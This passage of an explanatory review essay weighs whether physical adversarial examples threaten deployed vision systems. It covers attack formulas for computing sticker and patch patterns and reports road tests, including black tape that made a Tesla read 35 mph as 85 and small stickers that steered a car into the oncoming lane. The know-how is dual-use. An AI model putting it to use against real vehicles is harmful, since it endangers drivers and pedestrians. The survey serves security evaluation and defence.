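# Do physical adversarial examples threaten deployed systems in practice?

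## What is a physical adversarial example, and what would make it a practical threat?

A physical adversarial example is a real object or marking designed to make a machine-learning system misperceive it through the system's own sensor. The usual example is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it. People see a stop sign with some graffiti, but one recognition program, given pictures of the sign, outputs "speed limit 45". Researchers have made such objects since 2016, and *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) lists road signs, hats and clothing among them. Researchers still disagree about whether these objects threaten machines in daily use, especially cars with driver assistance and self-driving taxis.

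### From camera image to label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers, scores every label on a fixed list, such as "stop", "yield" and "speed limit 45", and outputs the label with the highest score. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable constants called parameters. A training program repeatedly runs labelled photographs through the network and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The trained network usually works well on pictures that resemble the training photographs, but training doesn't guarantee sensible output for pictures that someone has designed to fool it.

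A car has to locate signs as well as classify them, so it needs an object detector, which takes the whole camera frame and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. One-stage detectors such as YOLO favour speed, and two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN favour accuracy. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because the attacker has to defeat many overlapping boxes of different sizes at once. The first skeptical experiments, reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), centred on this difference.

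### From computed pattern to sticker

An adversarial example, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define it, is an input that someone has modified very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The simplest way to compute one turns training around. Training changes the parameters to lower the error; the attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture to raise it:

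$$X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

Here $X$ is the original picture, $y_{true}$ is its correct label and $J$ is the measure of error. The gradient $\nabla_X J$ gives, for each number in the grid, the direction of change that increases the error. The method changes every number in that direction by the same small amount $\epsilon$. Each change has little effect alone, but a picture holds hundreds of thousands of numbers, and all the changes increase the error together. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, so even much stronger noise does far less damage.

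This recipe assumes that the attacker can feed altered pixel values directly into the classifier, which someone at a roadside cannot do. Wei and colleagues define a digital attack as one that alters the pixels after the camera has captured them, and a physical attack as one that alters the object, or interferes with the camera's imaging, beforehand. Kurakin and colleagues carried out a simple physical attack by printing altered pictures on an office printer, photographing the sheets with a phone and running the photographs through a classifier.

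Road signs are harder to attack than sheets of paper indoors. The camera's distance, its angle and the light keep changing. The attacker can alter the sign's surface but not its background. Changes too faint for the camera to detect have no effect, and printers cannot reproduce every colour that a computer might choose.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed the stickered stop sign with these obstacles in mind. Their method searches for the pattern $\delta$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

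$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V} \, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

In the long term on the right, $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants ("speed limit 45"), and $J$ is now large when the output is far from that label. The $x_i$ are many different pictures of the sign. Some are real photographs from various distances and angles, and others are synthetic variations in brightness, cropping and shape. $T_i$ warps the pattern so that it sits on the sign correctly in each picture. Because the formula averages over all the pictures, a pattern that works tolerably from everywhere scores better than one that works perfectly from a single spot.

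$M_x$ is a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that confines the pattern to chosen parts of the sign. The first term keeps the pattern small, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. NPS, the "non-printability score", takes each colour in the pattern and multiplies its distances to every colour the printer can make, so a colour the printer can match exactly contributes zero.

To decide where to put the stickers, the team first computed a pattern over the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes where the classifier was most vulnerable. They then recomputed the pattern, using a mask to limit it to those spots. An attacker prints the result, cuts it out and sticks it on the sign. The stickers are easy to see, but the team shaped them like ordinary vandalism, which most people expect on a street sign and ignore. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker or poster like these, with a pattern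 computed to cause an error.

### What the attacker wants, knows and must achieve

Security research begins with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Work on road signs focuses mainly on two attacker goals. A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, so a car might run a stop sign. An appearing attack makes the system report an object that is not there, so a car might brake unnecessarily. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) regard stickers on a genuine sign as the most practical method for hiding attacks, and posters covering a whole sign as the most practical for appearing attacks. An attack that makes the software label a stop sign "speed limit 45" partly achieves both goals, because the system misses the stop sign and reports a false speed limit.

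The attacker's knowledge of the model matters just as much. An attacker with white-box access knows the target model's design and parameters, and can calculate the gradients in the formulas above directly. Eykholt and colleagues assumed this access. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Grey-box cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters.

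A picture that fools one model often fools another, even one with a different design. This property, called transfer, lets a black-box attacker compute the pattern on a publicly available model, the surrogate, with full white-box access, and then use the printed result against the real target. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat model for cars on sale because manufacturers keep their software closed.

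An attack's success can be measured at two levels. Model-level success is the share of camera frames or tests in which the attack fools the perception model, considered on its own. System-level success is the share in which the whole product shows or does the wrong thing. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages between the two in a self-driving car. After the detector has processed a frame, a tracker links its boxes across frames, a planner chooses a speed and a path, and a controller works the brakes and steering. The car then moves, which changes the next frame. If the detector misses a sign in a third of the frames, the tracker may still keep it throughout.

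Some cars go further and keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, a design that the 2024 paper calls spatial memorization. Against such a car, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

Most studies test the model alone. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences for autonomous driving, found some form of system-level evaluation in 16 of 63 works. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues criticise machine-learning security in general for the same focus on the model, drawing on their experience with a widely deployed commercial product.

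### The machines in question

Traffic sign recognition uses a car's camera to read signs, then either simply displays them to the driver or acts on them. Wang and colleagues found evidence of it in the manuals and websites of at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States in 2023.

Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the Model S manual, describes a function that stops the car at stop signs while cruise control or automatic steering is on. The car looks for the signs with its forward cameras and GPS data, slows down, stops at a red line shown on the display and waits for the driver to press the accelerator. Maps help, but the manual warns that even the newest ones lack some stop signs and that the function relies heavily on the cameras. If no red line appears, the car does not slow down.

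All of this is driver assistance, meaning automation that supports a human driver who remains responsible. The driver should be watching the road, and an attentive driver will usually recognise a stop sign with stickers on it. Sudden braking for a sign that does not exist is probably harder to correct, because the car has already begun to slow by the time the driver reacts.

Waymo, which operates driverless robotaxis in the United States, describes its system as a sequence of perception from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), prediction of what other road users will do, and planning. Before its cars serve a new area, the company maps it in detail, including stop signs, so a sticker on a permanent sign cannot alter the car's record of it. But the car has to detect a temporary stop sign at roadworks with its sensors as it approaches.

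Waymo has remote staff, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) says they do not continuously monitor the vehicles. They answer questions from the driving software, and in February 2026 about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. Software that mislabels a sign with high confidence would presumably not send a question.

Automatic licence-plate readers are a useful contrast because they do not control a vehicle. Police forces mount them on patrol cars or at fixed points. *License Plate Recognition*, an article in the US Justice Department's library, explains that the software searches each video frame for a plate-sized object, converts the characters to text, compares the text with a list of wanted plates and alerts an officer if it finds a match. This takes less than a second. The International Association of Chiefs of Police tells officers to confirm the characters by eye as far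 as they can, and under the City of Healdsburg's *Automated License Plate Reader Program*, in California, an alert alone does not justify a stop.

Officers do not always confirm a plate reader's match. EFF, a digital-rights group, reports wrongful stops that happened because the reader made an error and no officer confirmed the result. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026) lists more than 100 incidents of abuse, including wrongful stops and detentions. Human checks also do not protect against someone hiding a plate, because a plate the reader misses gives officers nothing to confirm.

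### Five conditions for a practical threat

A sticker that fools a model in a laboratory is a long way from a danger on the road. For a serious practical threat, five things must all be true:

1. The attack works from a moving viewpoint. A car closes in on a sign within seconds, and the pattern has to hold up as size, angle and light change.
2. It works on the product. Fooling a research model is not enough if the production system, the one in cars that people buy or ride in, reads the sign correctly.
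3. The error reaches the vehicle's behaviour. The tracker, the map, the other sensors and the driver each have a chance to absorb it.
4. Someone wants that outcome. A car that runs a stop sign at an unpredictable moment, with strangers inside, is of no obvious use to most criminals.
5. This method serves them better than a simpler one. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign could also unscrew it.

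An attack must meet all five conditions to be a practical threat. One that succeeds every time against a research model is harmless if no product shares the weakness, and one that works on every car on the market may still go unused if nobody has a reason to use it. Skeptics and people worried about these attacks often fail to address each other's arguments on this point. The first three conditions are technical, and attackers' methods can improve, so a negative result from one year may not hold the next. The other two depend on people and the alternatives available to them, so a better algorithm changes them much less.

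A documented malicious attack with real consequences would be direct evidence that all five conditions hold at once, so researchers have searched for one. Papers in this field often use "real-world" for any test outside a computer, including a drive past a sign that the researchers prepared themselves. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, propose a much stricter definition. The event must take place in a non-academic setting, at a business, government or other organisation that did not want it to happen, and someone must have intentionally caused harm or a risk of harm. By that standard, researchers who put stickers on a stop sign and drive their own car past it have carried out a physical attack but not a real-world one, even on a public road.

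Raff and colleagues argue that cases billed as real-world often fail this test, and they sort the shortcomings into six types. Sometimes the attacker has an easier route to the same goal, or would not get what a real attacker wants even if the attack worked. Sometimes the defender could largely stop the attack with ordinary measures outside machine learning. Other attacks exist only on curated academic datasets, with no full system around the model. Academics have also attacked production systems without malice, which leaves open who would do so maliciously. The remaining type is the security report, in which an outsider reports a weakness to the company, which then fixes it. Raff and colleagues grant that an adversary would have the means and a reason to exploit such a weakness, even if nobody has confirmed that one did.

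## Do the attacks survive a moving viewpoint?

The first printed attacks fooled a classifier in single photographs taken from close up and nearly straight on. In July 2017, four computer scientists at the University of Illinois tested whether a printed pattern could still fool a classifier as the view changed from an approaching car, and found that it mostly could not. Their paper started an exchange that lasted about a year.

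### Stop signs on office paper

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, photographed 180 stop signs from a car window and cropped the photos to the signs. They altered the crops with three standard methods: the one-step formula given earlier, a version that repeats it in smaller steps, and a slower search for the smallest change that works. To favour the attacker, they let the one-step method shift each colour value by 51 out of 255. They printed the original and altered crops on 520 sheets of A4 and photographed the sheets from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they estimated was equivalent to seeing a full-sized sign from a few metres.

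At half a metre, the YOLO detector found the stop sign on 65% of the unaltered sheets but on only 29% of those altered in repeated steps. At 1.5 metres, it found the sign on 28% of the unaltered sheets and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the detector missed most of the clean signs and left few detections for the attack to prevent. But another result also suggests that an attack's effect depends on distance. Coarser patterns, computed against a sign classifier with the one-step method, did more damage from farther away. YOLO found those signs 70% as often as clean ones at half a metre and 23% as often at 1.5 metres.

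Lu and colleagues explained both results by scale. A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so as it moves away, the fine detail of a pattern blurs and disappears, while a coarse pattern may take effect only at a distance. Each pattern therefore works only within some range of distances, which a moving car passes through.

Lu and colleagues also tested the attacks on the road. They printed large posters of altered and unaltered stop signs, cut out the signs and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign. They then drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen and YOLO running on a computer in the car. YOLO labelled one altered sign a sports ball in two frames and read it correctly in all the others. Otherwise it treated altered and unaltered posters much alike. Lu and colleagues argued that a few bad frames would do no harm if a car's software took a majority vote over recent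 frames.

They admitted that their attack pushed all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including the coordinates of the boxes, and so spent much of its effort on numbers unrelated to stop signs. A larger limitation was that all three methods computed a pattern for one picture without allowing for other views. The experiment showed that patterns made for one view fail in others. The paper left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works in most views. If nobody could, they expected adversarial examples to end up as "a curiosity with little practical impact".

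### Patterns computed for many views

Within days, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, published by OpenAI, disputed the claim that self-driving cars would be hard to trick. He agreed that ordinary adversarial pictures are fragile. When he altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier labelled it a desktop computer, enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right label. But when he computed the alteration over many randomly resized, rotated and shifted copies, the wrong label persisted under all of those changes.

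Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a general method called Expectation over Transformation. Like the sticker formula in the previous section, it averages over many views and penalises visible change. But it creates all its views by applying random distortions on a computer, and it measures the visible change after each distortion, as the camera would see it.

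To test the method on a solid object, Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16 and a turtle in two. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 photographs. The team also found that a pattern needs a larger visible change to survive a wider range of views.

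That summer the team behind the stickered stop sign also tested its patterns from a car. They mounted a phone on the vehicle, started filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign, and drove past it at up to 20 miles per hour. They gave the classifier every tenth frame, assuming that a real car would also sample frames and take a vote. The stickers made it output "speed limit 45" in 84.8% of the sampled frames, and a full-sign poster did so in all of them. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, gave the attackers' chosen wrong label in 87.5%, so a majority vote would have produced the attackers' label in each of these tests.

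### A cropped sign and a whole street

In October 2017 the Illinois group replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the sticker team's pictures and videos through two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detectors found every altered stop sign in the published pictures. In the videos they found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, and the full-resolution footage that the sticker team supplied on request gave the same result. The group thought the effect was so strong that they saw no point in a significance test.

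The difference lay in each program's input. In every test, the sticker team cropped the sign out of the frame and shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Signs 10 and 30 metres away then fill the same square, and stretching the crop also hides much of the slant. According to the Illinois group, the cropping removed most of the changes in scale and angle that the stickers were supposed to withstand.

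A detector has to find the sign itself, and the box it draws is usually a little off, so the pattern lands in a different place within the box each time. The detector also uses the sign's surroundings, which stickers on the sign don't change. And because each of YOLO's predictions draws on an area of at least 64 by 64 pixels, an attacker probably has to corrupt more pixels. The group saw no particular threat in an attack on a classifier that reads only neatly cropped signs, because a car has no use for one.

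The group also had a theoretical reason for doubt. For a pattern to work from every distance and angle, the network has to get a whole continuous family of pictures wrong. They found it hard to see why a network that is accurate on ordinary pictures would make such regular mistakes, and close cropping seemed to them the simpler explanation.

The argument was a sound criticism of the sticker experiment, but the new test also had a gap. The stickers had been designed to fool a small sign classifier rather than YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the detectors' success showed only that these stickers did not transfer. It left open whether other stickers could work. The Illinois group claimed only that there was no evidence yet that a physical object could fool a detector, not that detectors were immune. The sticker team repeated its test with crops placed partly at random. The share of pictures given the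 exact wrong label the team wanted fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other, but both still misread the sign in at least 90% of pictures.

### Attacks designed for detectors

Two months later, three of the four original authors, who had been sceptical, showed that an attack can survive a moving viewpoint. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and computed a single pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's confidence across frames from many of them. A change too small to notice was enough to hide a sign in one picture, but hiding it across a whole approach took a change so large that the sign looked plainly wrong.

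Printing the patterns made the attack harder still. The group fixed three patterns to a real stop sign and drove past. Faster R-CNN detected the sign fairly easily with the first two. With the most extreme pattern, it detected the sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a smaller ordinary sign nearby. The background mattered a great deal. A bright print of that pattern in front of trees escaped detection in all but one of 35 frames, while a dark print against the sky was detected in 43 of 67. Patterns confined to a small area, as a sticker would be, worked only occasionally. The researchers concluded that detectors have a kind of natural defence because they must find their own bounding boxes.

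By the end of the month, the sticker team had made a sticker that got past this defence. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) showed a video in which YOLO missed a stickered stop sign in nearly every frame until the camera was three or four feet away, too late for a car to stop.

The full account followed in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, changed the attack in three ways. They replaced the classifier's error measure with one that suits a detector. YOLO's second version divides a picture into 361 cells and considers five boxes in each, and the sign disappears only if none of those 1,805 boxes contains a stop sign with enough confidence. So the attack lowers the highest value among them:

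$$J_d(x) = \max_{s,\,b} P(s, b, \text{stop sign})$$

where $x$ is the scene, $s$ runs over the cells and $b$ over the boxes in a cell. The team also placed the sign at random positions and rotations during the calculation, because their early patterns had failed whenever the sign moved within the picture. Finally, they penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Smoother patterns kept working from farther away, which fits the Illinois group's explanation of why fine ones fail.

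They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, and filmed each while approaching from 30 feet (9 metres). The table gives the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 (the model attacked) | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLO v2 (the model attacked) | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
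| Faster R-CNN (transfer only) | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN (transfer only) | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Outdoors, the attack on YOLO would still have beaten a majority vote, but neither version would have done so against Faster R-CNN, which the team had not used to calculate the attack. The results are also limited by distance, because a car at 25 miles per hour covers 30 feet in less than a second. The videos therefore give little evidence about the earlier part of an approach, when a car would normally notice the sign and begin to brake. Eykholt and colleagues left tests from moving vehicles to later work. In early tests of an appearing attack, they put several copies of another sticker on a wall or a cupboard, and YOLO detected nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames.

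Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), a team from Georgia Tech and Intel, had meanwhile attacked Faster R-CNN directly and tested their signs in a car park. In *ShapeShifter*, they adapted Expectation over Transformation to this detector, which first proposes many regions that may hold an object and then labels each one. The attack raised the labelling error in all the regions at once. It altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white letters.

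The researchers put each of three altered, printed stop signs next to a real one and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 miles per hour while a phone on the windscreen filmed. The detector found the real sign in every frame. It recognised the first altered sign as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, and the other two in none of 445 and none of 367. The attacks worked despite the changing distance and moving camera, and having the real sign as a control makes this the clearest result of the exchange.

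In Chen and colleagues' other tests, all three patterns failed from 60 degrees to the side, because the calculation had not included slanted views. Fainter versions of the patterns did so badly indoors that the team left them out of the driving test. Most of the eight other detectors the team tried found the stop sign in photographs of the strong versions. The attack depended on white-box access to one research model, and the team doubted that many real products used such a model unmodified.

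### From a few signs to thousands

The experiments of 2017 and 2018 used a few signs in a few places, so they showed that the attacks can work but gave little evidence of how often they would. In 2023 Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *REAP*, using 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world. They digitally added a patch to each sign, adjusting it to look like a flat sticker seen at that sign's angle and in its light. They checked the method against photographs of 44 signs with and without a real printed patch.

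The attacker had full knowledge of the detector but only one patch for each type of sign. The table shows the percentage of signs that three undefended detectors failed to detect correctly.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 |
| One, 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| One, 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 |
| Two, 10 × 20 inches each | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 |

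Hingun and colleagues concluded that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. A 10-inch square patch raised the failure rate by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Pasting a patch onto a drawing of a sign, a common laboratory shortcut, exaggerated an attack's success by up to 50 to 60 points. Most of the exaggeration they traced came from ignoring lighting. Attacks succeeded 14 to 23 points more often when they left out the step that matches a patch to the brightness and contrast of its surroundings, while simplifying the viewing angle made less difference. By this measure, lighting hinders attackers more than the moving viewpoint, which had dominated the argument in 2017.

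Defence also looked feasible. After the researchers retrained the detectors on patched pictures, a small patch had almost no effect on any of them, but two large patches still made YOLOF fail on 57.7% of signs.

How reassuring this is depends mainly on the expected patch size. The two large rectangles, about the size the sticker team had used, hid or disguised at least half of the signs from every undefended detector. Hingun and colleagues considered patches of at least 10 inches less of a threat because people would notice them. But the stickered stop sign relied on people noticing the stickers and taking them for vandalism. The benchmark also consists of single photographs, so it cannot show whether a sign that disappears in one frame stays hidden for the rest of the car's approach.

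### Recent tests at close range

The newest physical tests have better controls in some respects, but they are still small and slow. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026) used a miniature research car whose onboard computer ran a detector they had trained on pictures matched to the car's camera. At 30 centimetres, the detector's confidence in an unaltered stop sign was 0.78, and large computed patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36. At 90 centimetres, the same patches lowered it by about 0.01 at most.

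This is the opposite of what a hiding attack needs, since a car has to read the sign from far off. D'Urso's team also included a control that earlier studies often lacked, plain white and black squares of the same size as the patches. At 30 centimetres these lowered the confidence by 0.27 and 0.23, and at 60 centimetres the large black square lowered it more than any of the computed patches. Some of the patches' apparent effect may therefore come from simply covering part of the sign. Neither the car nor the sign moved during the measurements.

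Other recent work is more favourable to attackers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers used the sticker team's 2017 algorithm to design two paper bars that covered about 19% of a real "speed limit 35" sign. Four modern classifiers, given photographs taken from 0.76 to 4.58 metres, read the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. With the researchers' defence, they read it correctly in 12. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes printed patches that follow the edge of a sign and leave its symbol clear, which the researchers tested from various distances and angles. Both studies attacked sign classifiers, so the Illinois group's 2017 objection applies to them too.

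*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a detector with footage from a moving car. A pedestrian wore an A4 patch on the chest while a phone in the car filmed from 20 metres away down to zero. The detector recognised the person with over 0.9 confidence when the paper was blank and failed completely when it carried the pattern. The comparison with a blank sheet makes the result more convincing, because the sheet covers just as much of the body. The car moved at only about 7 kilometres per hour, slightly faster than a brisk walk.

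### What a moving camera can and cannot do

The Illinois group was right about the patterns that existed in July 2017, but its hope that better ones might be impossible was mistaken. Patterns computed over many views can hide a sign from a detector throughout an approach, so a car maker cannot rely on movement alone for protection. The group also found that a pattern must be large and visible to survive many views. That finding has held up better, since the attacks that worked best covered much or all of the sign.

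None of these experiments used the perception system of a car on sale, which researchers began to test in work such as *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). None of the driving tests with a stated speed went above 20 miles per hour. Chen and colleagues' videos lasted 15 to 19 seconds, whereas a car at 45 miles per hour covers the same 200 feet in about three. Higher speed causes more blur, which could obscure a pattern, but it also gives the detector fewer frames in which to correct a mistake.

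## Do the attacks work on cars that people can buy?

Attacks have fooled several cars that people can buy, but in the broadest test, which covered four recent models, 28 of 30 attacks failed. Manufacturers keep their software closed, so researchers usually put an object by the road, drive past it and watch the dashboard. They learn whether the car displayed the right sign, but not how close the software came to making a mistake.

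Some teams computed a pattern, as the team behind the stickered stop sign had done. Others used plain tape, coloured film or projected light, which require no knowledge of machine learning.

### Tesla's wipers and lane keeping

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a team at the Chinese internet company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which reports tests of Tesla's driver-assistance package running software version 2018.6.1. The team had already found a way to break into the Autopilot computer, so unlike a roadside attacker, it could feed in pictures and read the resulting scores.

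Tesla's automatic wipers use a wide-angle camera instead of the rain sensor found in other cars. A neural network estimates from the picture how likely the windscreen is to be wet, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the wipers start when the score is high enough. The lab first attacked this network digitally. It added each of 50 random noise patterns to a picture that scored as dry and ran the results through the car's computer. In each round, it moved every pattern towards that pattern's own best version so far and the best version in the whole group. The score rose from 0.01 to 0.82 and the wipers began to run fast, although a person could hardly see any difference in the picture.

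In the physical test, the lab showed its patterns on a television and used the car itself to search for one that worked. Random specks barely raised the score, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A computer-graphics texture that resembles stone or water had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

This computed pattern worked on a production system through the system's own camera. Tesla replied that a television directly in front of the windscreen "is not a real-world situation that drivers would face", that it posed no safety problem and that drivers could set the wipers by hand. Tencent Keen Security Lab suggested that a screen could also stand by the road or on the back of the car in front, as on Chinese taxis that show advertisements in the rear window, but it reported no tests of those positions. Tesla seems right about safety, since wipers that start on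 a dry day do little harm.

In the more serious lane tests, the lab first tried to hide a lane line. It computed patches for the area around the line in a picture, then laid similar ones on a real road. The left line disappeared from the car's display, but a driver would probably notice even the smallest patches that worked. The lab concluded that Tesla's lane detection was hard to disable with discreet markings, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

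Creating a fake lane line took much less effort. The lab stuck a few small, plain stickers, with no computed pattern, on the ground at a junction, in a row that seemed to extend the car's lane line towards the wrong side of the road. With Autosteer, Tesla's automatic steering, switched on, the car followed them into the oncoming lane. The network's tolerance of broken lines made real lines hard to hide, but it may also have made the network easier to fool with a few stickers.

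The lab did not report the speed or number of runs for the wiper and lane tests, so their reliability is unknown. Four months later, a group at the car-electronics company Harman wrote that the fake-lane attack had not yet been demonstrated in real driving conditions. Tesla did not dispute the result, but answered that a driver can easily override Autopilot with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so.

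### Altered speed-limit signs

The Harman group was the first to report that computed traffic signs had fooled a commercial sign reader. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis and three colleagues used their own classifiers to compute altered speed-limit signs, without access to the car's software. They expected fewer than 5% of these signs to work on the car, so they screened out the weak ones before printing. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from many angles and ran the photographs through another classifier. About 100 signs fooled that classifier in more than 90% of the views, and the group chose by hand which of these to print at full size.

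They placed the printed signs among unaltered ones at a test range in the Negev desert. They drove the car past the signs for several laps at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour (19 to 43 mph) and recorded the sign reader's output from the car's internal network. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

The group counted a success if the car reported the false speed limit or if the sign reader froze for about a minute, which nobody had expected. It counted a missing report as a failure, although a driver relying on the display would then have missed the speed limit. The 40% success rate may therefore be too low by the standard of a hiding attack. But it is much too high in another respect, because it covers only signs that had passed both the television test and the selection by hand. Morgulis and colleagues did not name the car, give the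 exact number of signs or report any reply from its manufacturer.

In February 2020 the security company McAfee published an attack that needed only a strip of tape. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes 18 months of work that ended with tests on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. Both cars used a camera system from Mobileye, whose cameras were by then in more than 40 million vehicles.

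McAfee's researchers computed four stickers to fool their own classifier, which they ran on webcam pictures, and put them on a 35 mph sign. The Tesla displayed 85. The researchers then removed stickers to find the point at which the car would read the sign correctly again, but it never did. The computed pattern turned out to be unnecessary, because one piece of black electrical tape, about two inches long, was enough when it extended the middle bar of the 3.

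On these cars, the driver could set the cruise control to the displayed speed limit by tapping a lever twice. When a researcher did this after passing the taped sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. The trick seemed to work only the first time the driver engaged cruise control this way. McAfee described the misreading as highly repeatable and put its counts of test runs in a separate file.

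It is debatable whether the tape exploited a weakness peculiar to machines. Mobileye told Bloomberg that a human driver could also misread such a sign (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it, which is consistent with Mobileye's claim, because a person who misses the tape may simply read 85. But a driver would find a limit of 85 absurd on a suburban street, whereas the cruise control did not check whether the limit was plausible.

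McAfee told Tesla about the problem in late September 2019 and Mobileye in early October. Both were grateful, but neither announced a plan to fix the cars already on the road. According to TechSpot's *Researchers show how to trick a Tesla into speeding*, Tesla said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye said that it had designed the system to assist a human driver, and that autonomous cars would also use other data, such as crowd-sourced maps.

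McAfee also tested a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape did not fool it, though McAfee called this testing very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, and its newest cars did not appear to read speed-limit signs. The weakness was therefore real, but it was in an ageing product and could disappear only as owners replaced their cars.

### Projected light, coloured film and single runs

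Attackers can also use projected light. Nassi and colleagues wrote in 2020 about projected "phantoms" that mislead driver assistance within a split second. In experiments for *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), researchers projected a traffic sign from a drone, and a Mobileye 630 PRO notified the driver of a sign that was not there. The attack requires no computed pattern because the projected image looks like a traffic sign, and the device mistakenly treats any such image as a real sign.

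For *The Translucent Patch* (2021), Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with see-through film of a single plain colour. The car's screen showed a red traffic light as green when the film was cyan, and the car failed to detect a stop sign when the film was red. The team presented this as a motivating example, with a video, and did not report the number of trials or any reply from Tesla.

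The team's main attack was a computed pattern of blurry coloured ovals that hides stop signs but leaves other objects visible. They printed it on transparent paper, stuck it to the lens of a camera pointed at a screen and ran research detectors on the pictures, where it hid 42% of the stop signs. They never put this pattern on a Tesla, so the result holds only for research models. Their Tesla test shows that a coloured filter disturbs the car's colour vision. Both attacks require access to the camera itself, for instance through the supply chain.

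Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, returned to printed signs with computed patterns. They calculated the patterns on the research detector YOLO v5 and added blur and low resolution to the simulated views to imitate a camera in a moving car. They then tested altered speed-limit signs on a new 2021 car, which they did not name. One attack made the car miss the sign, and another made it report a wrong one.

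This result calls for caution because the team had tried each attack only once, as Wang and colleagues later learned by asking them. A 2024 test of an appearing attack on one Tesla model was also run only once. A single success cannot show whether an attack works every time or half the time, or whether it would work on other cars.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues investigated whether any published attack works on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 or 2024 model year, all from brands among the 15 best sellers in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which four they had tested. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed-limit signs, and car 2 recognised both, which gave five combinations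 of car and sign type.

The team chose three hiding attacks, the only ones whose inventors had shown them transferring between models in the physical world:

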